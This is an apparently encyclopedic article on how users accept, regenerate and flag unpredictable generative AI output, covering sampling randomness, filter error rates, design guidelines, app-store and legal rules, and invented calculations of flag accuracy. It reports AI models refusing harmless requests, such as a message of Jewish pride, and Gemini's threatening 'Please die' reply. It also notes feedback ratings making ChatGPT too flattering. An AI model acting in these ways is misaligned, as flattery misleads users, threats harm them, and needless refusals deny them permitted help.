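# User control over unpredictable AI output: acceptance, alternatives, and feedback that trains filters or models

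## Why AI output is unpredictable and what users can control

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but other systems draft emails, complete lines of code or shorten phone notifications. Some of their output is inappropriate, meaning that it is offensive, harmful or unsuited to the person or situation, whether or not it is factually correct. Developers train their models to avoid such output and add filters to block it, but nobody can list in advance everything that might hurt someone. Many products therefore also let users refuse an output, choose a different one or report it. Whether these options reduce inappropriate output or mostly give users the appearance of control has to be tested, and the answer depends partly on how the output is produced.

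### How one request gives different replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this draw as a weighted random choice. The software adds the token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next scores.

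A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate tokens. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before working out the probabilities. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance of being picked at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2, and 98% at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Small early differences can greatly change the rest of a reply, because each token depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with "Unfortunately" will continue differently from one that opens with "Sure".

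Developers want this randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits it with more fluent and creative text and more correct answers on reasoning tasks. The paper distinguishes it from a second kind, which comes from the computing system and persists at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how large the second kind can be. A model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

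The replies varied because the server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on other people's traffic. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum and, occasionally, a different token. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the server ran noticeably slower.

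This variation also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies were a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Replies varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm, so the instability is mainly in areas where it is unclear what a model should refuse. Another language model labelled the replies, and some of the apparent changes are its mistakes. Larger models may also be more consistent. Still, a developer who tries a request once and gets an acceptable reply can't assume that the model will respond the same way next time.

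Providers also change the models people use. *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru, reports that in the summer of 2026 many people complained that ChatGPT had begun to swear in ordinary conversations. The complaints coincided with a new model for free users, but OpenAI had not confirmed the cause.

*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "generative variability" for outputs that differ in character or quality when the input stays the same. This variability makes a bad reply hard to foresee, but also makes it worthwhile to ask again.

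### What filters miss and what they block by mistake

A filter is a second program, often a smaller model, that reads a request or an output and decides whether to block it. It can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error it makes more often. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had a range of models judge the same set of roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

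Those two are small general-purpose models used as filters, and the best filters do far better. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and the top ones caught 93–96% of harmful content with few false alarms. But the researchers deliberately excluded borderline content from the test, so that figure covers only the easy cases.

Results vary widely on harder material. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports how three filters handled medical questions. Llama-Guard blocked over 98% of the harmful questions but also 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones. ShieldGemma blocked as many harmful questions but only 1.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but only 46% of the harmful ones.

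*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they often treated the mere name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. The services missed coded hate speech that names no group. They also blocked arguments against hate, as well as slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

Training the model to refuse more often does not solve the problem either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly downloadable models and found practically no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message that only expressed pride in being Jewish, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both error rates below 1% on one test set. Better engineering can evidently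 reduce both errors together, but it helps much less where users disagree about what counts as bad.

### Bad for everyone, or bad for this person

Some output is bad by almost anybody's standard. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message that included the words "Please die", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Gemini had safety filters at the time, and Google acknowledged that the message violated its policies. More recently, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported overtly racist answers in the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. A developer can reasonably use one filter for all users to remove such output, because hardly anyone will miss it.

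Other output is wrong only for a particular person or situation. One iPhone user learned from Apple's automatic notification summaries that his girlfriend was leaving him. The summary's wording became the title of TechRadar's article, *‘No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment’*. The problem was the clipped tone, which would have bothered nobody in a summary of a parcel service's message.

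*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the personal version as a response that fulfils the request and is safe for the general population, but puts a particular group of users at risk. One example is the question of how long a person can go without eating, which is harmless curiosity from most people but dangerous from someone with anorexia. A filter with no information about the user cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding that information did not help much either. When 18 models were given a profile of the user with each request, they refused on average only 18.6% of the requests that were harmful for that user, and the best model refused 63.8%. These models are old by now, and the test counts refusal as the only safe response, although a careful answer would often serve such a user better than none.

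### One bad reply and three kinds of control

Users have three ways to deal with unpredictable output that training and filters don't prevent. With an acceptance step, the system's output is not sent, saved or acted on until the user approves it. Alternatives are several outputs for one request, shown together or one after another, from which the user chooses. Feedback is a user's judgement of an output, passed to the system or its developer. Design guidance covers all three. *The Design Space of Generative Models* (Morris, Cai and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of outputs offered and the reporting of safety problems among a designer's choices.

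Suppose someone asks an email assistant to reply to a colleague who wrote that her father has died and she will miss Thursday's deadline. The draft opens with a line of condolence, then cheerfully asks when she expects to deliver the work. A general filter would very probably let it pass because it contains no insults, threats or false statements.

The draft email goes out only when the user presses "Send", so a user who dislikes it can reject it. This acceptance step takes effect immediately and needs no further work from the developer. But it works only if the user notices the fault, and each rejection protects a colleague only from that email.

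The user then asks for more drafts. These differ because the model samples its output, and the user sends the one that leaves out the deadline. If the brisk tone had been much more probable than any other, all the new drafts might have shared it, and asking for more would not have helped.

Last, the user goes back to the first draft and flags it, choosing "insensitive" from a list of reasons. Flags, thumbs-downs and written comments are explicit feedback, which is judgement that the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is judgement that the system infers from behaviour, such as ignoring, editing or regenerating an output. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between what users do deliberately to affect a system and what the system picks up without their asking, for instance from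 their choice of words or delays.

The rejected draft and the choice of another are awkward cases. The user acted deliberately, but to get an email written rather than to give feedback, so the system has to guess what the user thought of the first draft. That guess can be wrong, since people also regenerate a text because it is too long or because they are curious to see another version. Developers still like implicit feedback because it takes no effort from users, so there is a lot of it. Luera and colleagues point out that users cannot see the system collecting it. This makes a wrong guess hard to correct.

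### Where the flag goes

The flag's effect depends on where the developer sends it, but the button looks the same in every case. Flags take four main routes, and one flag can take several.

A human reviewer can read the flagged draft and judge it against the company's rules. If the colleague's message comes with it, the reviewer will immediately see what is wrong. Human review is slow and expensive, so companies have to limit how much they send to reviewers. One way is to send them the items an automatic filter is least confident about. Hu found that this lowered the error rate on the remaining items for every model tested, though by very different amounts. A flag can also bring up an output that the filter confidently but wrongly passed. Review alone doesn't change the system, so the reviewer has to pass the case on.

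A personalised filter blocks, hides or reranks outputs for one user according to that user's judgements or rules. It suits the email because another user might find the brisk draft acceptable. But one flag isn't enough to identify the rule, because the user might want no deadlines in condolences, a warmer tone in general, or more care with this colleague.

The developer can also use the flag to adjust the filter that applies to all users. That fits the Gemini message, and Google told CBS News that it had acted to prevent similar outputs, though its statement didn't specify what it had done. This approach works poorly for the email, because a filter strict enough to stop that draft would also stop many decent emails from people who need to know the date.

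Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its scores. Developers usually do this after pooling judgements from many users. Retraining makes drafts like the first one less likely for everyone, but they can still appear because the model still samples.

| Route | When it can take effect | Whom it affects | What the user who flagged can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | When the reviewer reaches the case | Nobody, until the reviewer acts on it | A reply, if the company sends one |
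| Personalised filter | From the next output on | That user | Fewer outputs of the same kind |
| General filter | At the developer's next update of the filter | All users of the product | Perhaps a block, but no link to the flag |
| Retraining | With the next version of the model | Usually all users | Almost nothing, as much else changes at the same time |

The developer can also store the flag and do nothing with it, and the user would see the same thank-you message.

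### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this works. Guidelines and laws set out what companies ought to offer, and product documentation describes what they do offer, but not whether it helps. Calculations can show how much a review step or a choice among several outputs could achieve under certain assumptions. Randomised experiments can show that a design itself made the difference, though most use short sessions and invented tasks. Records from tools in daily use cover real work and large numbers of people, but a user's acceptance of a suggestion doesn't show that it was good. Prototypes of personalised filters show that such filters can be built and how a modest number of people got on with them. Laboratory tests of retraining show what feedback can do to a model under controlled conditions, and companies' reports on their own chatbots show what it did in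 practice, as far as the companies chose to publish. Audits, conversation logs and complaints come closest to showing whether a user's objection changed anything, but complaints underrepresent people who got what they wanted.

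## What guidelines and laws ask for, and what products offer

Years before ChatGPT existed, large software companies were advising designers on how to let users dismiss, correct and rate AI output. App stores and governments have since made parts of that advice compulsory. Most of the guidance covers the controls themselves, with much less on what a company does after someone uses them.

### What the guidelines recommend

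Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives designers 18 rules, grouped by whether they apply at the start, during use, when the system is wrong, or over time. Later guidelines build on it. Unwanted suggestions should be easy to dismiss or ignore (Guideline 8), and mistakes should be easy to edit, refine or undo (Guideline 9). A system that is unsure what the user wants should ask or do less (Guideline 10). One practitioner's example was a phone keyboard that offers three or four suggestions instead of completing the word itself. This design combines alternatives with acceptance, since no suggestion enters the text until the user picks it.

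Under Guideline 15, products should let people state preferences during normal use, for example by marking an email as important when the system had missed it. Guideline 17 adds settings that apply to the whole product. Under Guideline 16, the product should show immediately how a user's action will change its later behaviour, as one social network did when it told people that hiding an advertisement would affect which ones they saw later. Amershi and colleagues expected this to be difficult for products that run on a complex model and keep learning from behaviour, because there may be no simple way to tell users what their action will do. Retraining is an extreme case, because even the developer can't say what one flag among millions will change.

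The six IBM principles of Weisz and colleagues address generative systems specifically, and each comes with four strategies for putting it into practice. One strategy is to take advantage of several outputs. A product can show them all, like the image generator DreamStudio, which makes four pictures by default and up to ten if the user asks. Or it can generate several and show only the one the model ranks best, which may improve the output but leaves the user nothing to choose from.

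Another strategy is friction, which means slowing users down at important decisions so that they think before they accept. IBM's example is again a display of several outputs. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, showed a few drafts of each answer. So the IBM team expected a choice of drafts both to help people find a suitable answer and to make them read more critically. Only testing with users can show whether it has either effect.

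Weisz and colleagues tell designers to assume that harmful output will occur and to build ways to report and escalate it. They separately recommend collecting explicit and implicit feedback to improve the system's training.

Google and Apple have published guidance too. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), by Frik, Bernd and colleagues, Google's People + AI Guidebook recommends adapting the system in response to feedback and telling users what information the company collects, why, and how it benefits them. Frik and colleagues found little in the guidebook about what a feedback form should look like. They similarly criticise Microsoft's guidelines, which warn that users may not understand the feedback options but don't identify options that users do understand.

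In the machine-learning chapter of its Human Interface Guidelines, Apple advises developers to ask for explicit feedback only when necessary, to keep it voluntary, and to consider implicit feedback instead.

### How the companies tested their guidelines

The Microsoft team collected 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts, and reduced those to 20 draft guidelines. After eleven team members tried the drafts on 13 products, the team settled on a final count of 18. Then 49 design practitioners each checked a product they knew against every guideline. Across 20 products, they reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wordings of nine guidelines that the team had revised. They preferred the new wording for all but the guideline on feedback.

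This careful work shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products and mostly understand them, but not that breaking a guideline leaves users worse off. A keyboard could make its suggestions very easy to dismiss and still offer just as many offensive ones, and its users could still accept them. The products also predate the chatbot boom. They recommended music, planned routes, counted steps and sorted email, and the closest to a modern writing assistant was autocomplete.

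Guidelines 5 (match social norms) and 6 (avoid reinforcing biases) are the closest to inappropriate output. Practitioners rated these two the least clear and often decided that they didn't apply. One saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, while another pointed out that the same product's default female voice suits the stereotype of a secretary. A third typed "black" into a photo search and got pictures of family members. If trained evaluators disagree this much about a single product, expert inspection is a weak way to find output that hurts people. Amershi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, called for more diverse evaluators and said that their guidelines only begin to deal with fairness. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* also warns against using the 18 guidelines as a simple checklist.

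Weisz and colleagues used much the same method. Eighteen practitioners, most of them user-experience designers at IBM, examined nine commercial products, including ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They found 286 examples of the strategies in use. Four practitioners thought the principle on trust and reliance was irrelevant to the image or music generator they were examining. The researchers disagreed and added examples of bias and poor representation in creative work.

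But the team left several strategies out of this exercise because outsiders can't see how another company did its design work. One of these was testing and monitoring for harm, the strategy most directly about harmful output and the one tested least. It was tried only in two 90-minute workshops, where a team of four and a team of ten used the principles to think of improvements to their own products and produced 46 and 56 ideas, respectively. These results again concern whether designers find the advice clear and useful.

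In *Unlocking the User Experience of Generative AI Applications*, Google researchers Tibdewal, Paul and colleagues (2024) showed each of three prototypes to five people: a messaging app, a travel chatbot and a travel search tool. People liked a "Generate again" button, especially when they could say what should change, such as the price of a trip. Control over the responses made them more confident about using the apps, so the researchers recommend offering several responses to choose from. However, users didn't know when to stop regenerating once the results became repetitive, and some took a request for feedback as an invitation to change the subject. The researchers therefore suggest attaching the feedback request to a particular response and asking for a reason.

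A test with fifteen people can reveal a confusing button, but it is too small to show whether choosing among responses leads to better ones. The researchers also didn't compare the chosen responses with the rest. Confidence is an awkward goal too, because a more confident user may check less. Showing that a design reduces harm would require giving it to only one of two similar groups and counting the inappropriate outputs that each group sent or used. None of the three companies did this in developing its guidelines.

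### What the rules require

The most specific rule for everyday apps comes from a company, Google, which runs Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. Google announced its first separate policy on generative AI in October 2023, to apply from early 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Google modeled the policy on an older rule that required apps showing other users' posts to include a reporting button.

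Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Its wording on using those reports is weaker: developers "should utilize user reports to inform content filtering and moderation". The policy sets no deadline for reviewing a report and does not require developers to answer the person who sent it. Google (2024) reminded developers that apps that break the policy risk rejection or removal, which is a real threat for a small company. However, a Google reviewer can quickly check whether an app has a reporting button but has no easy way to see whether users' reports changed a filter.

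The policy is narrow in two other ways. It covers only offensive content, which would hardly include the tactless reply to a bereaved colleague from the previous section. It also leaves out many products. Google explains that the policy applies to chatbot apps in which the chat is a central feature, image generators, and apps that create voice or video recordings of real people, but not to apps that make limited use of AI. MobileSyrup's *Google says Android apps must allow you to report AI-generated content* lists summarising apps and productivity apps among the exceptions. An email program that drafts replies and an app that only shortens messages would therefore probably be exempt, although both can easily produce tactless text.

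Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* makes developers responsible for preventing offensive output. They still need effective filters even if users can report what gets through.

China's written rules go further. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 15 requires providers to set up convenient channels for complaints, publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, deal with them promptly, and report the outcome. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and inform the authorities.

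An earlier draft, from April 2023, would have given providers three months to prevent rule-breaking content reported by users from recurring, through training or similar means. The final version has no such deadline. Of the rules discussed here, that draft came closest to requiring providers to change a model in response to a user's report. It would have been hard to satisfy, since retraining makes bad output rarer but doesn't rule it out. Chinese law also bans a good deal of political speech, so the complaint channel can be used for censorship as well as to help users.

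The European Union's AI Act covers accepting or rejecting output, not flagging it. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so the lawmakers evidently didn't think the power to reject output was enough.

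Article 14 gives the right to overrule the system to the overseer, such as a recruiter, and not to the job applicant. It also doesn't cover most everyday chatbots and writing assistants, because they are not high-risk systems under the Act. The Article does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

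The Act also requires companies to keep collecting and analysing data on high-risk systems after release. Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could supply part of this data, but they found no official standard for how a company should ask for feedback.

### What 40 products offered

Frik and colleagues' study is the closest look at feedback forms. Two of its four authors are academic researchers in Berkeley, and two work at the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, as they stood in March 2025. Thirty-two let users give feedback on the AI. The eight that didn't included Yelp's AI assistant, Tripadvisor's AI and one of eBay's own features. All the products were free and available in English, and many came from companies with large design teams, so the 80% with a feedback mechanism is weak evidence about smaller companies' products.

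Many of the 32 used a slightly modified general form for rating satisfaction or reporting bugs. Almost all asked for negative feedback, and fewer asked for positive feedback. Users could often rate a single text response, but only rarely an image or a whole conversation. A user whose chat had gone wrong gradually would usually have had to pick one reply to blame. Some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile version.

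Next, 24 eBay employees who design AI features or advise on them each rated three of 12 products against 11 criteria, such as how easily users could find the form and whether it asked about offensive or biased output. They noted many of the faults the researchers had noted, and chatbots did no better than shopping features.

Then 13 eBay users tested a clickable mock-up of a better form. Each watched a short video of an AI feature and imagined that it had gone wrong, for instance by giving a biased or offensive answer. They showed the researchers how they would report the problem to eBay.

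### Why users with a serious complaint passed over the thumbs

The test users readily chose the thumbs-down for an answer that was merely unhelpful. When asked to imagine something worse, such as potential harm, some ignored the thumbs at first. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem or reach customer support, and some wanted to raise it with the chatbot itself. Users were most likely to ignore the thumbs when they thought a click would only register a vote, not open a form where they could describe what had happened. A thumbs-down can also seem too mild for a threatening answer, because users would give a dull answer the same rating.

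A flag icon beside the thumbs confused some users, who couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. One user found that five stars had "too many shades of gray." Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs as the main way to give every kind of feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu, where some users with serious complaints had looked for a way to report them. They also warn that a label such as "Not helpful" may lead people to think about usefulness and forget about harm. With two ways to complain, a company that counts only thumbs-downs will miss some of the worst cases.

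All the users noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, even if they weren't sure what the buttons were for, and they took them in more quickly there than above the output. When the buttons lay on top of an image, some people never saw them. Buttons that appear only when the user hovers over a response or holds a finger on it are also hard to find. A text label helped, especially in bold, and many users understood from the words "Give feedback" alone that they could add details.

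Placement didn't make clear what the feedback was about, though. When a feature returned both a written answer and a row of products, people disagreed on whether the thumbs buttons below referred to the products, everything on the screen or the feature in general. A developer who trains a model on these votes is partly training it on opinions about something other than what the buttons were meant to rate.

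### Which reasons users could choose, and which they understood

After a thumbs-down, many products offered a list of reasons, which always covered ordinary quality problems such as relevance, accuracy and tone. Only some products also offered harm, bias or offensive content as reasons, and Frik and colleagues don't say how many. Some put these reasons on a second level of the menu, while others included just one or two of them or moved them to a separate "Report" page.

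Such gaps can distort what a company learns. Without an option to report offensive output, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about it, and its statistics will then suggest that hardly anybody minds. Frik and colleagues therefore advise keeping these options even if people seldom choose them. The tactless condolence email is easier to report, because "tone" was a common reason. But a developer who sees only "tone" won't know that a death in the family made it wrong.

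The wording of the reasons caused misunderstandings too, and the researchers suggested changes:

| Reason in the test form | How test users understood it | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Stereotyping or bias" | Some couldn't see how it applied to eBay; those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate" | "Offensive or biased" |
| "Harmful or unsafe" | Most thought "unsafe" meant physical danger rather than, say, harassment; nobody relied on this reason alone | "Inappropriate or harmful" |
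| "Legal or copyright issue" and "Privacy issue" | They doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law | "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" |
| "Not what I was looking for" | Several found it vague, and thought a thumbs-down was enough | Something specific, such as "Left out important info" |

Merging reasons makes the form easier to use but gives the developer less information. A slur and a stereotype about who makes a good nurse may need different filters, but users would report both as "Offensive or biased". A text box can recover some of this detail. Several users believed the company was more likely to use their feedback if they chose a reason and also wrote a comment. They thought eight was a reasonable number of reasons and preferred short labels to full sentences. Most either weren't sure they could choose more than one reason or assumed they couldn't, so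 they might report only one problem with an answer that is both false and insulting.

### After the user presses "Send"

Most of the products gave no indication of whether feedback would change the model for everyone or only the user's own results, who would read it, or what data went with it. A few explained some of this in a form that opened after the click, and in some cases the vote had already been sent by then. "Learn more" links usually led to general policies that rarely mentioned feedback. Six years earlier, Microsoft's Guideline 16 had called for products to show users immediately how their actions would affect the AI system's future behavior.

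Some test users doubted that anybody at the company would read their reports or fix the problem. The mock-up's form mentioned problems specific to AI, which made people more confident that eBay would act, and several took the thank-you message as a sign that it would treat their feedback seriously. But the mock-up was only a set of clickable screens, so nothing users entered could change a model or a filter. A team that judges a feedback form by how people feel about it can therefore end up with one that only reassures them. Frik and colleagues partly guard against this by advising companies to explain how they use feedback and not to promise a personal reply. However, they also recommend assuring users that their feedback will be taken seriously, which is true only if somebody at the company does so.

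The findings on buttons and wording are plausible but come from only 13 users, all eBay customers in the United States aged 36 to 70. Five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. The users reacted to imagined faults in a shopping service, and a person who has just received a cruel message may behave differently. eBay funded the academic researchers' work with a grant and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the academics ran and analysed the user tests themselves.

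The larger gap is that nobody measured later output. A better form should bring in more and clearer reports, but the company can use them well, leave them unread or even make the model worse with them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when thumbs ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering. eBay plans to base a new form for its AI features on the mock-up. The company could count how often those features produce offensive results before and after its developers act on the reports.

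## What review, choice and flags can achieve in principle

Part of what a review step or a flag can achieve can be calculated from how often the system produces inappropriate output and how often users overlook it. Three small models with invented numbers show which quantities matter most and when these measures stop helping.

### One draft or three

Suppose that a writing assistant has an acceptance step and that 1% of its drafts are inappropriate. Users overlook 10% of the inappropriate drafts and never reject a good one.

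With one draft per request, 10,000 requests produce 100 inappropriate drafts. Users catch 90 and overlook 10. They accept 9,910 drafts, so the slip-through rate (the share of accepted outputs that are inappropriate) is 10 in 9,910, or about 0.1%. The acceptance step stops nine-tenths of the inappropriate drafts but leaves 90 users with nothing to send.

If the assistant shows three independent drafts, the chance that all three are fine is 0.99³, or 97.03%, so the chance of seeing at least one bad draft rises from 1% to 2.97%. The chance that the user rejects every draft falls from 0.9% to 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. But the slip-through rate stays at about 0.1% if users pick at random among the drafts they find acceptable, because each of those drafts still has a 1-in-991 chance of being a bad one that the user overlooked.

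Offering three drafts therefore helps users who would otherwise have nothing to send, but it doesn't make the sent messages any safer, and it exposes more people to bad output. That exposure hardly matters for a tactless email, which wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but it matters a lot for a message like Gemini's "Please die", because reading it does the harm and the user can decline it only afterwards.

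The result depends heavily on the assumption that users pick at random, whereas real users presumably compare drafts. If they always chose an appropriate draft when there was one, the slip-through rate would fall below one in a million. If they always preferred a bad draft that they hadn't recognised as bad, perhaps because it was funnier, the rate would triple to 0.3%.

| Invented scenario | User sees a bad draft | Nothing usable | Slip-through rate |
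|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1% | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| Three independent drafts, random pick | 2.97% | Under 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| Same, but users prefer the bad draft they overlooked | 2.97% | Under 0.0001% | 0.30% |
| Three identical drafts | 1% | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| Three drafts, all bad ones fall in 2% of requests | 1.75% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Three independent drafts, users overlook 20% | 2.97% | Under 0.0001% | 0.20% |

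### When the drafts resemble each other

It is generous to assume that the three drafts fail independently. If they are copies of one another, the user gains nothing from having three. More realistically, some requests are delicate, such as a reply to a bereaved colleague. Suppose 2% of requests are delicate and each draft for them has an independent 50% chance of being inappropriate, while drafts for the other 98% are always appropriate. The overall share of bad drafts is still 1%, but the chance that all three are bad is 0.25%, which is 2,500 times as high as it would be if every draft had an independent 1% chance of being bad.

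The slip-through rate also rises, from 0.10% with one draft to 0.17% with three, because users send a generated draft for more of the delicate requests. Nearly half of the users with a delicate request would reject a single draft and perhaps write the email themselves. Given three drafts, most of them find one that looks acceptable, but one in eleven acceptable-looking drafts for delicate requests is bad.

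Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar repeated outputs are in meaning by having language models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

That comparison makes the answers look more uniform than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Even so, when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Three answers drawn at random from that collection would all use a river about half the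 time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that repeated answers from each of 38 models stayed close together.

None of these studies measured whether a second draft is likely to be inappropriate when the first one is. Two drafts can share an idea and differ in tact, though drafts probably tend to be similar in tone too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so asking the model for drafts that differ in tone may help.

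### Reviewers who stop looking

The slip-through rate is roughly the share of bad drafts multiplied by the share of those that users overlook. If reading three drafts makes people skim, and they overlook 20% instead of 10%, twice as much bad text goes out. How much attention people give to suggestions has to be measured in experiments, but there is good reason to doubt that they would overlook only 10%.

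*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well people can tell bad items from good ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before calling an item bad. A user who can recognise a tactless sentence may still accept one because the last two hundred drafts were fine.

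This happens reliably when people search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans. Studies have found miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed when targets were rare, but people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there. If users of the writing assistant overlooked 30–40% of bad drafts, the slip-through rate with a single draft would be 0.3–0.4%.

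The true figure may be lower. The shift was smaller in studies that didn't tell people after each image whether they had been right, and users of a writing assistant don't get that kind of feedback on whether each email was tactful. Searching a picture for a knife also differs quite a bit from reading one's own email. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be inflated.

Another explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and argue for this explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a reminder that bad drafts do occur might correct a criterion that has drifted but would do less for a user whose mind is wandering.

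A developer can improve the model and gain less than expected if users then overlook a larger share of the bad drafts. For example, if bad drafts fall from 2% to 1% of all drafts but users overlook 20% of them instead of 10%, the bad drafts that users miss still make up 0.2% of all drafts.

### How many flags are right

The second model concerns what a developer can learn from flags. It assumes that 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are bad. Users flag 5% of the bad outputs, which makes 50 correct flags, and 0.05% of the 99,000 good ones, which makes about 50 wrong flags. About half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though users are 100 times as likely to flag a bad output as a good one.

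Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates:

P(bad | flag) = P(bad) × P(flag | bad) ÷ [P(bad) × P(flag | bad) + P(good) × P(flag | good)]

With these numbers, the probability that a flagged output is bad is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.000495), or 50.3%. Before the flag, the odds that an output is bad are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies those odds by 100, making them about even.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem in computer security. He imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, 98% of the alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate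 is what limits such a detector.

Developers have more room to improve flags, because users miss so many bad outputs to begin with. If a better form raised the share of bad outputs that users flag from 5% to 50% without adding wrong flags, the share of flags that are right would rise from half to 91%. Getting more people to take part wouldn't raise that share. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, model each user by the chance of not reviewing an item at all, the chance of flagging a fake item after reviewing it, and the chance of leaving a genuine item alone. If twice as many users review items with the same accuracy, right and wrong flags both double, so half of them are still wrong.

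The share of flags that are right also falls as the product improves. If 0.1% of outputs were bad and users behaved as before, 9% of flags would be right. A team that learned to trust flags early on could be badly misled by them later.

### A filter that trusts every flag

A filter has to generalise from the outputs users flag. Blocking only those outputs would be nearly useless, because the users who flagged them have already seen them and 95% of the bad outputs never got a flag. Suppose each flag makes the filter block ten later outputs that resemble the flagged one, and that these are bad if the flagged one was bad and good if it was good. Among the next 100,000 outputs, the filter would block about 500 bad ones and 495 good ones. This would remove half of the bad outputs, but also about one harmless output for each bad one. Most people would accept that loss to get rid of threats, but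 few would accept it to get rid of a brisk tone.

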